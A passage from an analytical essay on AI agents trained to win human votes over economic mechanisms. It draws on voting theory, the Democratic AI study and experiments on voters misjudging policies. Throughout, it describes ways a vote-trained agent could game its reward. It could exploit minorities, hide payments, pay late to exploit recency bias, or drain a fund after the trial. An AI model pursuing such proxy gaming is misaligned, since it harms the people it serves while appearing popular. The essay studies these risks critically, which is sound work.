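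If the agent in this example receives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, it earns as much by winning with 21, 21, 21, 0, 0 as with 21, 21, 21, 18, 19, which wastes nothing and leaves the losers only slightly worse off. The agent doesn't seek waste, but training gives it no reason to prefer either outcome, so its choice depends on which one its search finds. If a wasteful rule makes winning easier, for example by paying three people a bit more and stopping the other two from working, the reward doesn't penalize the waste.

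The Democratic AI agent trained against a fixed baseline, which stops the chain after one step. The agent also couldn't turn two of the equally endowed tail players against the third unless they behaved differently. Koster and colleagues looked for majority cycles in their simulated tournament of nine mechanisms and found none, as one would expect when the same three people, with similar interests, always form the majority. People in a real population differ by age, region, occupation and much else, which gives an agent many more ways to assemble a majority.

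In HCMD-zero, the mechanism competed against a copy of itself, so the baseline moved, and contributions did not collapse. But HCMD-zero used the same game, with the same restrictions on whom the agent could single out.

An agent trained on one election at a time would reach a sequence like the one in the table only by chance. An agent rewarded for winning a whole series of elections would have a reason to plan it, because people it had already made poor would need less to be won over in later elections.

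### Victories or votes

An agent rewarded for winning needs only three of the five votes. An agent rewarded for each vote can get at most four, because no division of 100 coins lets all five voters receive more than 20. It therefore earns more reward by offering 25, 25, 25, 25, 0 than by making any offer that benefits only three voters.

This reduces the number of losers from two to one but doesn't limit how much that person loses. An offer of 20.2 coins to four people and 19.2 to the fifth also gets four votes. If people vote for whichever mechanism pays them more, the agent earns the same reward whether the fifth person loses less than a coin or everything.

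Real voters are less exact, and someone facing a tiny gain may vote either way. Suppose instead that the probability of a favourable vote rises smoothly with the gain, along the S-shaped curve that Koster and colleagues used for their virtual players. Let $d_i$ be person $i$'s gain as a fraction of their baseline payment, so that going from 20 coins to 25 is a gain of 0.25 and going from 20 to 0 is a gain of −1. Let $s$ be the slope, which sets how sharply people respond. The probability that person $i$ votes for the offer is then

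$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s d_i}} \approx \frac12 + \frac{s d_i}{4} - \frac{s^3 d_i^3}{48},$$

where the approximation holds when $s d_i$ is not much bigger than 1 in either direction. Adding this up over $n$ voters gives

$$\text{expected votes} \approx \frac n2 + \frac s4 \sum_i d_i - \frac{s^3}{48}\sum_i d_i^3.$$

When gains and losses are all small, the middle term outweighs the last term, and the agent wins votes by raising the sum of everyone's proportional gains. Votes are then a good proxy for total earnings if people start out equal.

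But if the offer only moves coins around, the gains sum to zero and the middle term disappears:

$$\text{expected votes} \approx \frac n2 - \frac{s^3}{48}\sum_i d_i^3.$$

Cubing gives large numbers far more weight than small ones. A person who loses everything contributes −1 to the sum of cubes, while four people who each gain a quarter contribute only about 0.06 in total. The sum is negative, so the expected number of votes goes up. The reward rises when a few people lose a lot and many gain a little, because a further loss barely changes the vote of someone who is already almost certain to vote against the offer.

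The table gives the expected votes from the exact formula.

| Offer | Slope 1.4 | Slope 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each (no change) | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Four people get 25, one gets 0 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| Three people get 33.3, two get 0 | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| One person gets 40, four get 15 | 2.46 | 1.88 |
| Three people get 21, two get 0 | 1.95 | 1.70 |

For the offer that leaves one person with nothing, the approximation gives 2.55 votes at a slope of 1.4, close to the exact 2.54. At a slope of 5 it gives 4.94, which is useless as an estimate, though the direction is right.

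At a slope of 1.4 the agent gains little by ruining anyone, and it slightly prefers to ruin two people rather than one. It switches to ruining one person at a slope between 2.2 and 2.3. So a reward for each vote limits the number of losers only when voters respond fairly sharply.

The row in which one person gets 40 coins shows a benefit of the same asymmetry. An agent that enriches one person at the expense of four loses votes, and it loses more as the slope increases. A vote-based reward therefore protects decently against a small elite.

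The offer that opened this section, shown in the last row, does badly because a gain of one coin in 20 is too small to sway these voters. It beats the baseline only if the slope is above about 32. Offers that waste less can match the baseline at lower slopes. At a slope of 1.4, the agent could destroy about 3 of the 100 coins and still match the baseline's 2.5 votes. At a slope of 5, it could destroy about 21 by giving three people a little over 26 coins each and the other two nothing.

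Koster and colleagues' virtual players also had a slope of 1.4, but on a different scale from the 1.4 in the table. Their slope multiplies a player's payout divided by endowment, summed over ten rounds. In an equal group where everyone contributes everything, each player's payout is 1.6 times their endowment in every round, or 16 times over the game. If payout is instead measured as a fraction of the baseline payment, the slope is about 22. At that slope, an offer that gives four people 25 coins and the fifth nothing would win almost four votes. The agent's simulated voters were therefore sensitive enough to payout to make taking from a minority worthwhile, at least if the minority had no way to respond.

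### What a ballot leaves out

Because each ballot counts once, votes don't record how much people care. Computer scientists who study voting measure the resulting loss of welfare by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best available option and the welfare of the option a voting rule picks. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a distortion of 3 means the rule can pick an option with a third of the achievable welfare. Welfare here is people's average utility, so distortion doesn't measure how the losses are spread among them.

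Distortion has no limit without restrictions on utilities, even with two options and five voters. Suppose the baseline pays the voters 0, 0, 0, 50 and 50 coins, and the offer pays them 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The offer wins by three votes to two, and total earnings fall from 100 to 3. If the offer paid hundredths of a coin instead of single coins, the ratio of the baseline total to the offer total would be a hundred times larger.

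Researchers usually rule this out by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, for example by requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1. Even then, distortion can be high, as the classic bounds summarised by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) in *Distortion of AI Alignment* show. With $m$ options, any rule that picks a winner without using chance has a distortion that grows at least in proportion to $m^2$. Plurality, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins, achieves this rate. Any rule that always elects the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, when one exists, has infinite distortion. Choosing by a weighted lottery reduces distortion, but it still grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt m$.

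The bounds are much better if utilities behave like distances on a map, so that people who agree about one option tend to agree about others. Many natural rules then have a distortion below a constant, however many options there are. But redistribution doesn't fit this assumption. The first two people both like (21, 21, 21, 0, 0), which gives each of them 21 coins, but only the first likes (21, 0, 0, 21, 21), which gives the second nothing.

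Gölz and colleagues' own results apply more directly to a vote-trained agent, because they assume the same kind of voter. They study language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each person has their own utility for each answer, between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing one answer over another follows the S-shaped curve, with slope $\beta$. If each person makes one comparison, then no training method, however much data it has, can guarantee a distortion below

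$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is about 1.16 at a slope of 1.4, about 2.5 at a slope of 5 and about 5 at a slope of 10.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences and a large majority with weak ones. Suppose the slope is 5, 20% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, while every other option's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority chooses against it only about 62% of the time. The other options also win half of their comparisons with one another, so the data don't show which option is A. If there are many options, a method that has to guess will almost always choose a different one.

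Sharper voters make this worse, as in the five-person example. Votes reveal how much someone cares only if that person votes a little randomly, because the randomness shrinks as the stakes rise. Someone who always votes for the better option, even when it is only slightly better, shows only which option they prefer. Asking the same person the same question many times would recover the strength of their preference, provided their answers varied, but players in the Democratic AI study voted only once.

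Training methods differ in how close they come to the bound. In the standard method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a single scoring function to everybody's choices and then train the model to score well on it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ for steep slopes, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. Developers normally also require the model to stay close to its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback, which instead looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat on average, achieves the minimum exactly.

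The guarantee for Nash learning works because the agent must get at least half of the expected votes against its rivals, including the policy with the highest welfare. An agent trained against a fixed baseline gets a weaker guarantee. If people's votes follow the curve and the agent's mechanism gets at least half of the expected votes, Gölz and colleagues' central inequality implies that average utility is at least the baseline's average utility divided by the expression above. At a slope of 5, that is about 39% of the baseline's average. Winning the vote therefore prevents the group from losing everything, at least while voters are somewhat random, but it allows a large average loss and guarantees nothing to any particular person.

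In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to test how training on preferences affects particular groups. They turned each person's ratings into a single simulated choice between two coffees and trained on those choices. Two methods that served everyone the same mixture of coffees, one of them Nash learning, raised average welfare compared with serving the four coffees in equal proportions, but lowered it for several of the subgroups examined. For the worst-served group, distortion, where higher is worse, was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under equal proportions, so learning from people's preferences left that group worse off than ignoring those preferences. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08.

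The evidence is exploratory, because Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups partly by judgement and had already seen the data. Coffee is also an easy case to fix, since giving one group its favourite takes nothing from another. A policy agent that divides a common fund usually can't give one group more without giving another less.

### A majority that re-elects itself

Simulated elections over taxes show both a majority that exploits a minority and a majority that keeps changing. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to play workers with different biographies, such as a teacher, an engineer and an entrepreneur. The workers chose how many hours to work under a tax schedule, and the revenue was split equally among everyone. In the voting experiments, the workers elected a planner by majority at the end of each tax year, after the candidates published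 their reasoning and a proposed schedule.

In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other, though nobody had programmed a coalition into the simulation. Their utility stayed at around 8,000 units, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. The coalition lasted throughout this run, although in theory it should be fragile because the excluded worker can always offer one of the other two a better deal.

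In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year. Welfare jumped when an unusually good planner took over and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues conclude that such turnover can produce higher welfare than a fixed tax schedule based on optimal tax theory. Their welfare measure divides each worker's utility by their income, so the poor count for more. The turnover could reflect majority cycles, though erratic voting by the language model would produce much the same pattern. Either way, a minority is probably better off with constant turnover than with a stable coalition, because today's losers may be on the winning side next year.

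This is thin evidence about vote-trained agents. Karten and colleagues describe one run of each kind, and a single 8-billion-parameter model played every worker. In the three-worker run, utility also fell whenever the model judged a worker dissatisfied with the taxes, so part of the 25% gap may reflect displeasure rather than lost income. Most importantly, the planners won elections but were not trained on votes. The experiment shows that majority voting can sustain exploitation, which an agent trained to win such votes could discover.

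### A minority that can walk away

The most informative test comes from the Democratic AI study, in which Koster and colleagues trained a second agent the same way as HCRM but replaced the virtual players, which imitated people, with simulated *rational players*. The rational players knew the mechanism exactly, and after each round they adjusted their contributions in the direction that would raise their own return if nobody else changed. They voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two agents had the same game and reward and differed only in how their simulated players decided what to contribute.

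In unequal groups, the agent trained on rational players learned to neglect the head player and pay out mainly to the three tail players, who had three of the four votes. This is what one would expect from the five-person example.

The agent's mechanism won simulated votes by making a minority pay, but when 736 people played under it and HCRM, HCRM won 57.2% of the votes. Under the agent's mechanism, the head players quickly stopped contributing, which shrank the fund for everyone, including the tail players whom the mechanism favoured. Surplus was clearly lower than under HCRM.

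The votes did not punish the mechanism equally everywhere:

| Endowments | Votes for HCRM | Share |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 2, 2) | 82 of 148 | 55.4% |
| (10, 4, 4, 4) | 74 of 144 | 51.4% |
| (10, 6, 6, 6) | 96 of 144 | 66.7% |
| (10, 8, 8, 8) | 98 of 152 | 64.5% |
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 71 of 148 | 48.0% |

In equal groups there is no minority to exploit, and the two mechanisms performed almost identically. HCRM won about two-thirds of the votes in the moderately unequal groups. In the two most unequal conditions combined, it won only 156 of 292, or 53%, a margin that could easily be chance. Koster and colleagues present this as evidence that favouring the majority fails even under the greatest inequality, but it lost only narrowly there. An agent that neglects the head player could win nearly half the votes in those groups, so an election between these two mechanisms would have protected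 the head player only weakly.

The agent did not anticipate the head players' reaction. Its reward was the same one that produced HCRM, so the fault must lie in the simulated players. These rational players adjusted gradually, following the slope of their own return, and the game lasted only ten rounds. Perhaps they kept contributing for longer than a person would after seeing most of the fund go to others. People can also stop contributing out of resentment, which the rational players did not have.

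The head player's importance to the fund protects little more than the 10 coins they could keep by not contributing. If they contribute all 10, those coins become 16, so the group gains 6. A mechanism could pay the head player just over 10 for contributing everything and nothing for contributing less. The head player would then have a slight reason to contribute, and the three tail players would share almost all of the 6 coins, or about 2 each per round, whatever their own endowments.

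So a majority that needs a minority's contribution has a reason to pay for it, but only slightly more than the minority could keep by withdrawing. In this game, players can always keep their endowment, so that minimum is a generous 10 coins. It would be much lower for people who can't easily leave or hide their wealth, such as farmers whose land a government taxes. Real head players would probably demand more than the minimum, since people in bargaining experiments often reject offers they find insulting. An agent would learn to offer more only if its simulated players also rejected low offers.

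The protection is also weaker for a poor minority. In a (10, 10, 10, 2) group, the poor player's 2 coins add 1.2 to the group's total, so the three rich players gain at most 0.4 each from keeping that player in the game, compared with 2 each when the minority is a head player with 10 coins. The voting formula in the Democratic AI study would partly make up for this, because it divides payouts by endowments, so a small payout can win a poor player's vote. But an agent rewarded only for victories would gain little from that vote if it already had the other three.

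Koster and colleagues say that the tyranny of the majority is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in most real income distributions. That is fair, but it means the elections tested the method on a minority that was rich and hard to replace. The elections don't show how the method would treat people with little to contribute, such as those too ill to work, whom a majority could neglect without becoming poorer.

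A minority is therefore safest from a vote-trained agent when the majority would lose a lot by driving it away and the simulated players used to train the agent react as the real minority would. In unequal groups, the majority stood to lose a lot by driving away the head players under both agents, but only the agent trained on imitations of people treated them accordingly.

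## What happens when voters misjudge what a policy pays them?

The voters in the five-person example knew exactly what each mechanism paid them, so an agent could win a vote only by making that voter better off. When people misjudge their own payoffs, an agent can also win the votes of people it makes poorer. The agent doesn't need a model of voter psychology, because if some policies look better than they are, a search for the most popular policy will tend to find them.

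### The most popular of a thousand policies

Suppose the benefit $V$ that voters perceive in a policy is its true benefit $T$ plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$V = T + \varepsilon$$

Let $T$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent normal variables across the possible policies, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average policy is as good as the baseline. Assume for now that all voters make the same error about a given policy, so the policy with the highest $V$ is the most popular.

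The perceived benefit then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the most popular of 1,000 policies looks about $3.24 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 4.6$ units better than the baseline. The true benefit and the error have equal variance, so on average half of this apparent gain, about 2.3 units, is error.

Voters who chose this policy would be disappointed, but they would still gain 2.3 units. The best available policy would have given them 3.24, so their misjudgement cost them about one unit. Searching further still helps. The most popular of a million policies looks 6.9 units good and is worth about 3.4. In general, a policy that looks $v$ units good is worth, on average,

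$$v \cdot \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the standard deviations of benefit and error. If errors are three times as large as the real differences between policies, the most popular of 1,000 looks about 10 units good and is worth about 1. Error of this kind can waste most of a search, but more searching never makes voters worse off.

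That changes if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose voters judge most policies perfectly but overestimate the benefit of one in 1,000 by 10 units. The table compares the average true benefit of the most popular policy in the two cases.

| Policies searched | Normal errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
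| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

A search through 100 policies usually includes no misjudged policy and picks a good one, but a search through 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, which then wins almost regardless of its merits. If errors have no upper limit and follow a power law (a distribution in which huge values are rare but not extremely rare), the winner's true benefit eventually falls back towards that of a policy picked at random. This is a simple case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that how badly a proxy fails depends on the tails of the error.

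A policy picked at random is still no worse than the baseline in this model. The agent can do real harm only if the policies that mislead voters also cost them coins. Suppose a mechanism takes 10 coins from each of the five people without their noticing and visibly gives each of them 8. Everyone goes from 20 coins to 18 but believes they now have 28, so all five vote for the mechanism. If the agent takes twice as much and returns the same proportion, both the apparent gain and the real loss double. Protecting minorities wouldn't help here, because all five people vote for a policy that harms all of them.

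### Coins paid out and coins kept

The voting formula in the Democratic AI study is similarly incomplete, because it includes a player's payout but not the coins the player kept.

If the group has $E$ coins in total, contributes $C$ of them, and the fund grows by a factor of $m$, then

$$\text{total payout} = mC, \qquad \text{total return} = E + (m-1)\,C.$$

In the game, $m$ was 1.6, so each contributed coin created wealth and raised both total payouts and total returns. If $m$ were below 1, contributions would destroy wealth, so they would still raise total payouts but lower total returns.

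Take a hypothetical multiplier of 0.8. A player who contributes 10 coins and gets 8 back ends the round with 8, while a player who contributes nothing ends it with 10. Over ten rounds, the contributor loses 20 coins. But the formula compares payouts divided by endowment, which add up to 8 for the contributor and 0 for the player who kept everything. With the slope of 1.4, the probability that a player votes for the mechanism under which they contributed is

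$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4 \times 8}} \approx 0.99999.$$

An agent trained on this formula would be rewarded for getting players to put coins into a fund that destroys a fifth of them. Koster and colleagues based the formula on votes in games with a multiplier of 1.6, so this calculation tests the proxy and does not predict how people would vote with a multiplier of 0.8. Real players would probably notice their losses and stop contributing.

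Even at a multiplier of 1.6, a higher payout always means a higher return only for the group as a whole. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, a head player in a (10, 4, 4, 4) group who contributes everything can end a round with 8.8 coins instead of 10. By the formula, that player would almost certainly prefer this mechanism to one under which they contributed nothing and kept all 10 coins. An agent can therefore win a virtual head player's vote by getting that player to contribute at a loss.

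It isn't clear which quantity real players considered when they voted. Koster and colleagues' regressions on the votes did not include the coins a player kept. HCRM also won more votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies than the regressions explain, so something else affected the votes.

The screen may have drawn players' attention to payouts. After each round, it showed how the referee had divided the fund next to how an equal split would have divided it. Another panel showed full returns, so players had that information too. If they still voted on payouts, they were partly misjudging what they earned, whereas votes based on returns would mean the agent trained on a slightly wrong model of how players voted. The study recorded every player's return, so adding it to the regressions would be an easy way to test which one players voted on.

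### Votes for the worse of two policies

Experiments in which people vote on a reform before trying it provide better evidence of misjudgement. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* that voters notice a new policy's direct costs and benefits but underestimate how much it will change other people's behaviour.

One experiment tested whether voters misjudge a policy's payoffs by using a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if both cooperated. Participants voted on whether to keep the game as it was or add a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) repeated the vote with the same payoffs and also tested two reforms of their own. The table shows what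 a player earns in each case.

| Policy | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Tax | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Tax plus prize | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Prize without tax | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 |

The tax lowers every number in the top row, but it makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players would earn 5 each without the tax and 8 each with it. Even so, about 53% of participants in the comparable part of the original experiment voted against the tax. In the replication, 72.5% of 120 participants voted against it.

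Ghidoni and colleagues ran their sessions in Valencia, mostly with students at a large public university. The original participants came from Brown and Berkeley, and Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that this contrast may explain the difference. In each session, participants played five rounds without the reform and then voted in groups of six. The computer picked one member's vote at random and applied it to the whole group for five more rounds, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically.

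The payoffs show how large a mistake a voter has to make. Suppose a selfish player expects the other player to cooperate with probability $q$ under the tax and $r$ without it. The player's best choice is to cooperate under the tax, which earns $2+6q$ on average, and to defect without it, which earns $5+6r$. The tax is therefore worth having only if

$$2+6q > 5+6r, \quad\text{or}\quad q-r > \tfrac12.$$

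A voter should support the tax only if they expect it to raise cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. When Ghidoni and colleagues imposed the tax by a coin toss, cooperation rose by 53 to 75 percentage points, depending on the round. By this arithmetic, the tax raised a selfish player's payoff by between 0.2 and 1.5 points a round. When a participant's vote had brought in the tax, cooperation rose by 73 to 98 percentage points and the gain was larger. Voters who opposed the tax were mostly wrong about their interests, but opposing it was reasonable for someone who expected cooperation to rise by only 40 percentage points.

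Participants' stated beliefs fit this explanation. Among those voting on the tax, a person who expected 10 points more cooperation under it was about 9 points less likely to vote against it. People also overestimated cooperation in the existing game by about 17 points on average, despite having just played it for five rounds. Across the three reforms, nearly two-thirds of the people who voted against reform were both too pessimistic about the reform and too optimistic about the existing game. But participants stated these beliefs after voting, so some may have adjusted them to justify their votes.

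In a recent experiment, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini also found that a majority preferred the inefficient policy. According to Ghidoni and colleagues' summary, support for efficient reforms rose with cognitive ability and with voters' confidence that other people would understand the reform. So even a voter who fully understands a reform may oppose it if they think nobody else does.

### Mistakes or preferences?

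People can oppose a policy that would make them richer without misjudging what it pays them. Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011), in *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?*, tested support for a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their purchases do to others. In their experimental market, some buyers' purchases imposed costs on other participants. Participants' behaviour was consistent with an aversion to taxes, and support seemed to rise when the revenue went to more narrowly targeted groups.

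People might vote against a tax that would leave them better off financially because they misunderstand it or because they dislike it. *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation* says that people often oppose such taxes even when the taxes improve their material wellbeing, and that distrust, poor understanding and a sense of unfairness or coercion can all contribute. If voters understand a tax and still resent it, an agent that avoids the tax is giving them what they want. They earn less as a result, but their welfare may not fall if the measure of welfare counts their resentment.

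An agent might try to make an unpopular tax acceptable by combining it with something popular. Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl (2023), in *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?*, tested this in an online experiment with a tax and a subsidy that both aimed to reduce consumption of a harmful good to the best level for society. Support for the combination was the average of support for the two policies alone, so packaging won no extra votes. This suggests that at least this simple way of disguising a cost doesn't work very well.

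In a 2022 paper, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre report on their survey of a representative sample of French people after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel taxes. They asked about a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return in equal payments to every adult. Most respondents would have rejected it. Respondents tended to overestimate how much they would lose, and wrongly believed that the policy would hit the poor hardest. Opponents also tended to dismiss favourable information about the tax, so telling people the facts changed few minds. Part of this may be reasonable distrust, because a government can promise a dividend and later cancel it.

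Voters can also give recent results too much weight. American voters judge presidents mainly by the economy in the election year. In surveys and experiments published in 2014, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz found that people meant to judge the whole term but substituted the latest year because it was easier to recall or find out about. When Healy and Lenz gave people growth figures for the whole term, the extra weight on the final year disappeared.

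A policy agent could learn to exploit voters who judge a policy by its most recent payments. Suppose one mechanism pays a player 10 coins in each of ten rounds, for a total of 100. Another pays 8 coins in each of the first eight rounds and 13 in each of the last two, for a total of 90. A voter who judges by the last two rounds will choose the second mechanism and earn 10 fewer coins.

The Democratic AI agent had little chance of learning to pay late. Its virtual voters gave every round equal weight, and it had no clock or memory, although it could in principle have learned something about timing from how contributions usually change during a game. An agent with a clock, trained on the votes of people who remember the ending best, would have the means and the incentive to pay late.

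### Winning votes with a prize that is never paid

Ghidoni and colleagues' other reforms provide the closest evidence that a designer can win people's votes by taking their mistakes into account. They aimed to make a good reform attractive to voters who wrongly expect others to keep defecting.

The revised reform keeps the tax and adds a prize for anyone who cooperates while the other player defects, with an equal penalty for the defector. Under the tax alone, a lone cooperator earns only 2 points, less than the 5 each player earns when both defect in the original game, so pessimists oppose it. The prize raises the lone cooperator's earnings to 7 points, so pessimists support the revised reform. Once it passes, both players usually cooperate. When they do, nobody collects the prize and each earns 8 points, the same as under the tax alone.

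Opposition fell from 72.5% to 58.3% when Ghidoni and colleagues added the prize to the tax, and to 30% when they removed the tax and made the prize bigger. The second drop isn't due only to the prize, because without the tax, players also earn more when both cooperate and lose less when both defect. The first comparison better isolates the prize's effect. With the prize, about 14 fewer voters in every 100 were opposed, although it added nothing to what either player earns when both cooperate.

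The researchers designed these reforms by hand and used the prize to win votes for beneficial changes. But an agent rewarded for votes would have the same incentive to attach such a prize to a harmful policy, if the prize won votes there too.

The original game already contains a harmful policy that should appeal to mistaken voters. Suppose people have lived under the tax for years, and everyone cooperates and earns 8. An agent proposes to abolish it. Without the tax, everyone would earn 9 if they all kept cooperating, and a player who defected alone would earn 11. A voter who neglects other people's responses therefore sees a gain of 1 to 3 points. But after the repeal, both players have a reason to defect, and they end up with 5 each. Dal Bó and colleagues expect voters to wrongly favour this kind of change, because its benefit is direct and its cost comes from how people adjust.

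### Do mistakes cancel out?

Individual mistakes may matter little in a large electorate if some voters overestimate a policy and others underestimate it, because their errors partly cancel. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out a version of this argument in 1785. Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of picking the better of two policies. A majority of three voters picks correctly about 57% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters does so more than 99.9% of the time.

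The argument depends on voters erring independently and being right more often than not. If each of the 1,001 voters has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. In the replication in Valencia, only 27.5% of participants chose the better policy. A larger electorate of similar people would have been even more certain to reject the better policy.

Mistakes that voters share do not cancel out when their judgments are averaged. In the example with 1,000 policies, suppose 1,000 people judge each policy and each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Averaging removes almost all of the error, and the most popular policy is worth close to the maximum of 3.24 units. If instead half the variance in each person's error is shared by everyone, the winner appears to be worth about 4.0 units, but 1.3 of those are error, and adding a million more voters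 would barely change either number.

Voters share mistakes when they see the same misleading screen, forget the same early rounds or fail to foresee the same reaction. An optimiser compares a huge number of policies, and shared overestimates raise its reward while independent mistakes mostly average out. The policies it finds will therefore produce more shared mistakes than the policies used to check voters' judgement. A survey of existing policies could make voters look quite reliable, because a typical policy might produce few shared mistakes.

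### Does experience correct them?

Experience with a policy protects against voters' misjudgments better than having a large number of voters does. Ghidoni and colleagues held a second vote after participants had played five rounds under whichever policy the first vote selected. Opposition fell for the tax alone and for the tax with the prize, but not for the prize alone, where it was already lowest.

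Voters in the Democratic AI study had already played under both mechanisms, so they didn't have to guess how other players would respond. This probably removed most of the neglect of others' responses that Dal Bó and colleagues describe. All the consequences also occurred within the game, whereas many real policies have effects years after the vote.

Experience also corrects overestimates of a policy more reliably than underestimates. Voters who adopt a policy because they overestimate it will live under it and have a chance to discover the problem, while voters who reject a policy because they underestimate it may never find out. A vote-trained agent that learns only from accepted policies might likewise never learn that a rejected policy was better than expected. In a game, players can avoid this by trying both options before they vote, but a country can't easily run its economy under two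 tax systems before choosing one.

Some errors persist even after direct experience. After five rounds of the unreformed game, Ghidoni and colleagues' participants still overestimated how much people cooperated in it. Those who had cooperated more were more optimistic about others, which suggests that they were partly generalising from their own behaviour. Healy and Lenz's voters put too much weight on the end of the presidential term, even though they had lived through all of it.

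### Has a vote-trained agent exploited such mistakes?

The experiments on bad policy show that voters misjudge their payoffs and that these mistakes can decide elections. The prize reforms show that a human designer can win votes by taking the mistakes into account. No published experiment has shown a vote-trained allocation agent exploiting them among human voters, because nobody has yet trained an agent in a setting where it could do so and then put its mechanism to a human vote.

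The two studies that trained agents and tested them on people gave the agents little opportunity to exploit voters' errors. In Democratic AI, the virtual voters always knew their payouts exactly, so the agent gained nothing in training from a mechanism that would confuse real people about theirs. The only error it could exploit was that the formula left out the coins players kept, and with a multiplier of 1.6 this did little harm to the group's total earnings.

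HCMD-zero's virtual voters learned from real votes instead of following a fixed formula. If the people in the experiment tended to overvalue the last few rounds, for example, the virtual voters could have learned to do the same. Balaguer and colleagues did not report any sign that the mechanism exploited such a habit. But better models of voters can make this problem worse because they also imitate people's mistakes, and the agent trained on them gets the same reward for a vote won by mistake as for one won by paying people more.

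## Can people judge a mechanism they do not understand?

Participants in the tax experiments knew how much they would earn from every outcome and still misjudged the reform. Voters can also misjudge a rule because it is too complex to work out, because its effects on other people are hidden, or because its effects come after the vote.

A remedy for one of these obstacles may not help with another. Simplifying the rule doesn't show people what their neighbours received, and they can't work out what it will pay next year from a full list of past payments.

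Hidden effects on others matter because people vote partly on fairness. Suppose five people vote on the offer of 21, 21, 21, 0 and 0 coins against a baseline of 20 each, and one of the three gainers would not support a rule that leaves anyone with nothing. If everyone can see all five payments, the offer loses by three votes to two. If people see only their own payment, it wins by three to two, although nobody is wrong about their own payoff. If an agent could influence what people see, training it to win votes would therefore reward it for keeping payments private.

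### A fund that runs out after the vote

Delay is the easiest obstacle to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a group owns a fund of 100 coins that grows by 5% each round, after which a policy pays some of it out. Policy A pays 5 coins a round forever, while Policy B pays 12 coins a round until the money is gone.

| After round | A: paid so far | A: left in fund | B: paid so far | B: left in fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
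| 5 | 25 | 100 | 60 | 61 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 120 | 12 |
| 11 | 55 | 100 | 132 | less than 1 |
| 27 | 135 | 100 | 132 | 0 |

People who try each policy for ten rounds before voting receive 120 coins from B and 50 from A, so B wins easily. But B exhausts the fund in round 11, after paying about 132 coins in total. A passes that total in round 27 and keeps paying.

An agent that searches for popular policies would do worse than B. If a policy pays $p$ coins every round, the fund after $t$ rounds is

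$$F_t = 20p - (20p-100)\times 1.05^t.$$

The largest steady payment that lasts through a ten-round trial is about 12.95 coins, which empties the fund in round 10. If voters judge policies by what they have received, this payment is the most popular steady policy.

A trial of 27 rounds would let voters see that A beats B. But an agent trained on 27-round trials could pay about 6.83 coins a round and empty the fund in round 27, paying 184 coins in total compared with A's 135. A longer trial would delay the collapse, but the agent would still be rewarded for causing it.

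Showing voters the balance would help more. After ten rounds, A has paid out 50 coins and has 100 left, while B has paid out 120 and has 12 left. Voters who added the two numbers would prefer A to B, but they would like a third policy even more if it paid nothing and let the fund grow to 163.

Not everyone who prefers B is mistaken. Someone who values a coin 5% less for each round of waiting would value both policies equally, at 100 coins today, and someone more impatient would prefer B. B is worse if welfare means total payments over a long period, or if it includes people who join the group after round 11 and had no vote.

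### A learned rule and its simpler copy

In the Democratic AI game, the mechanism could not borrow from later rounds in this way, because it paid out the whole fund every round and the next round started afresh. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which a group can run down its resources.

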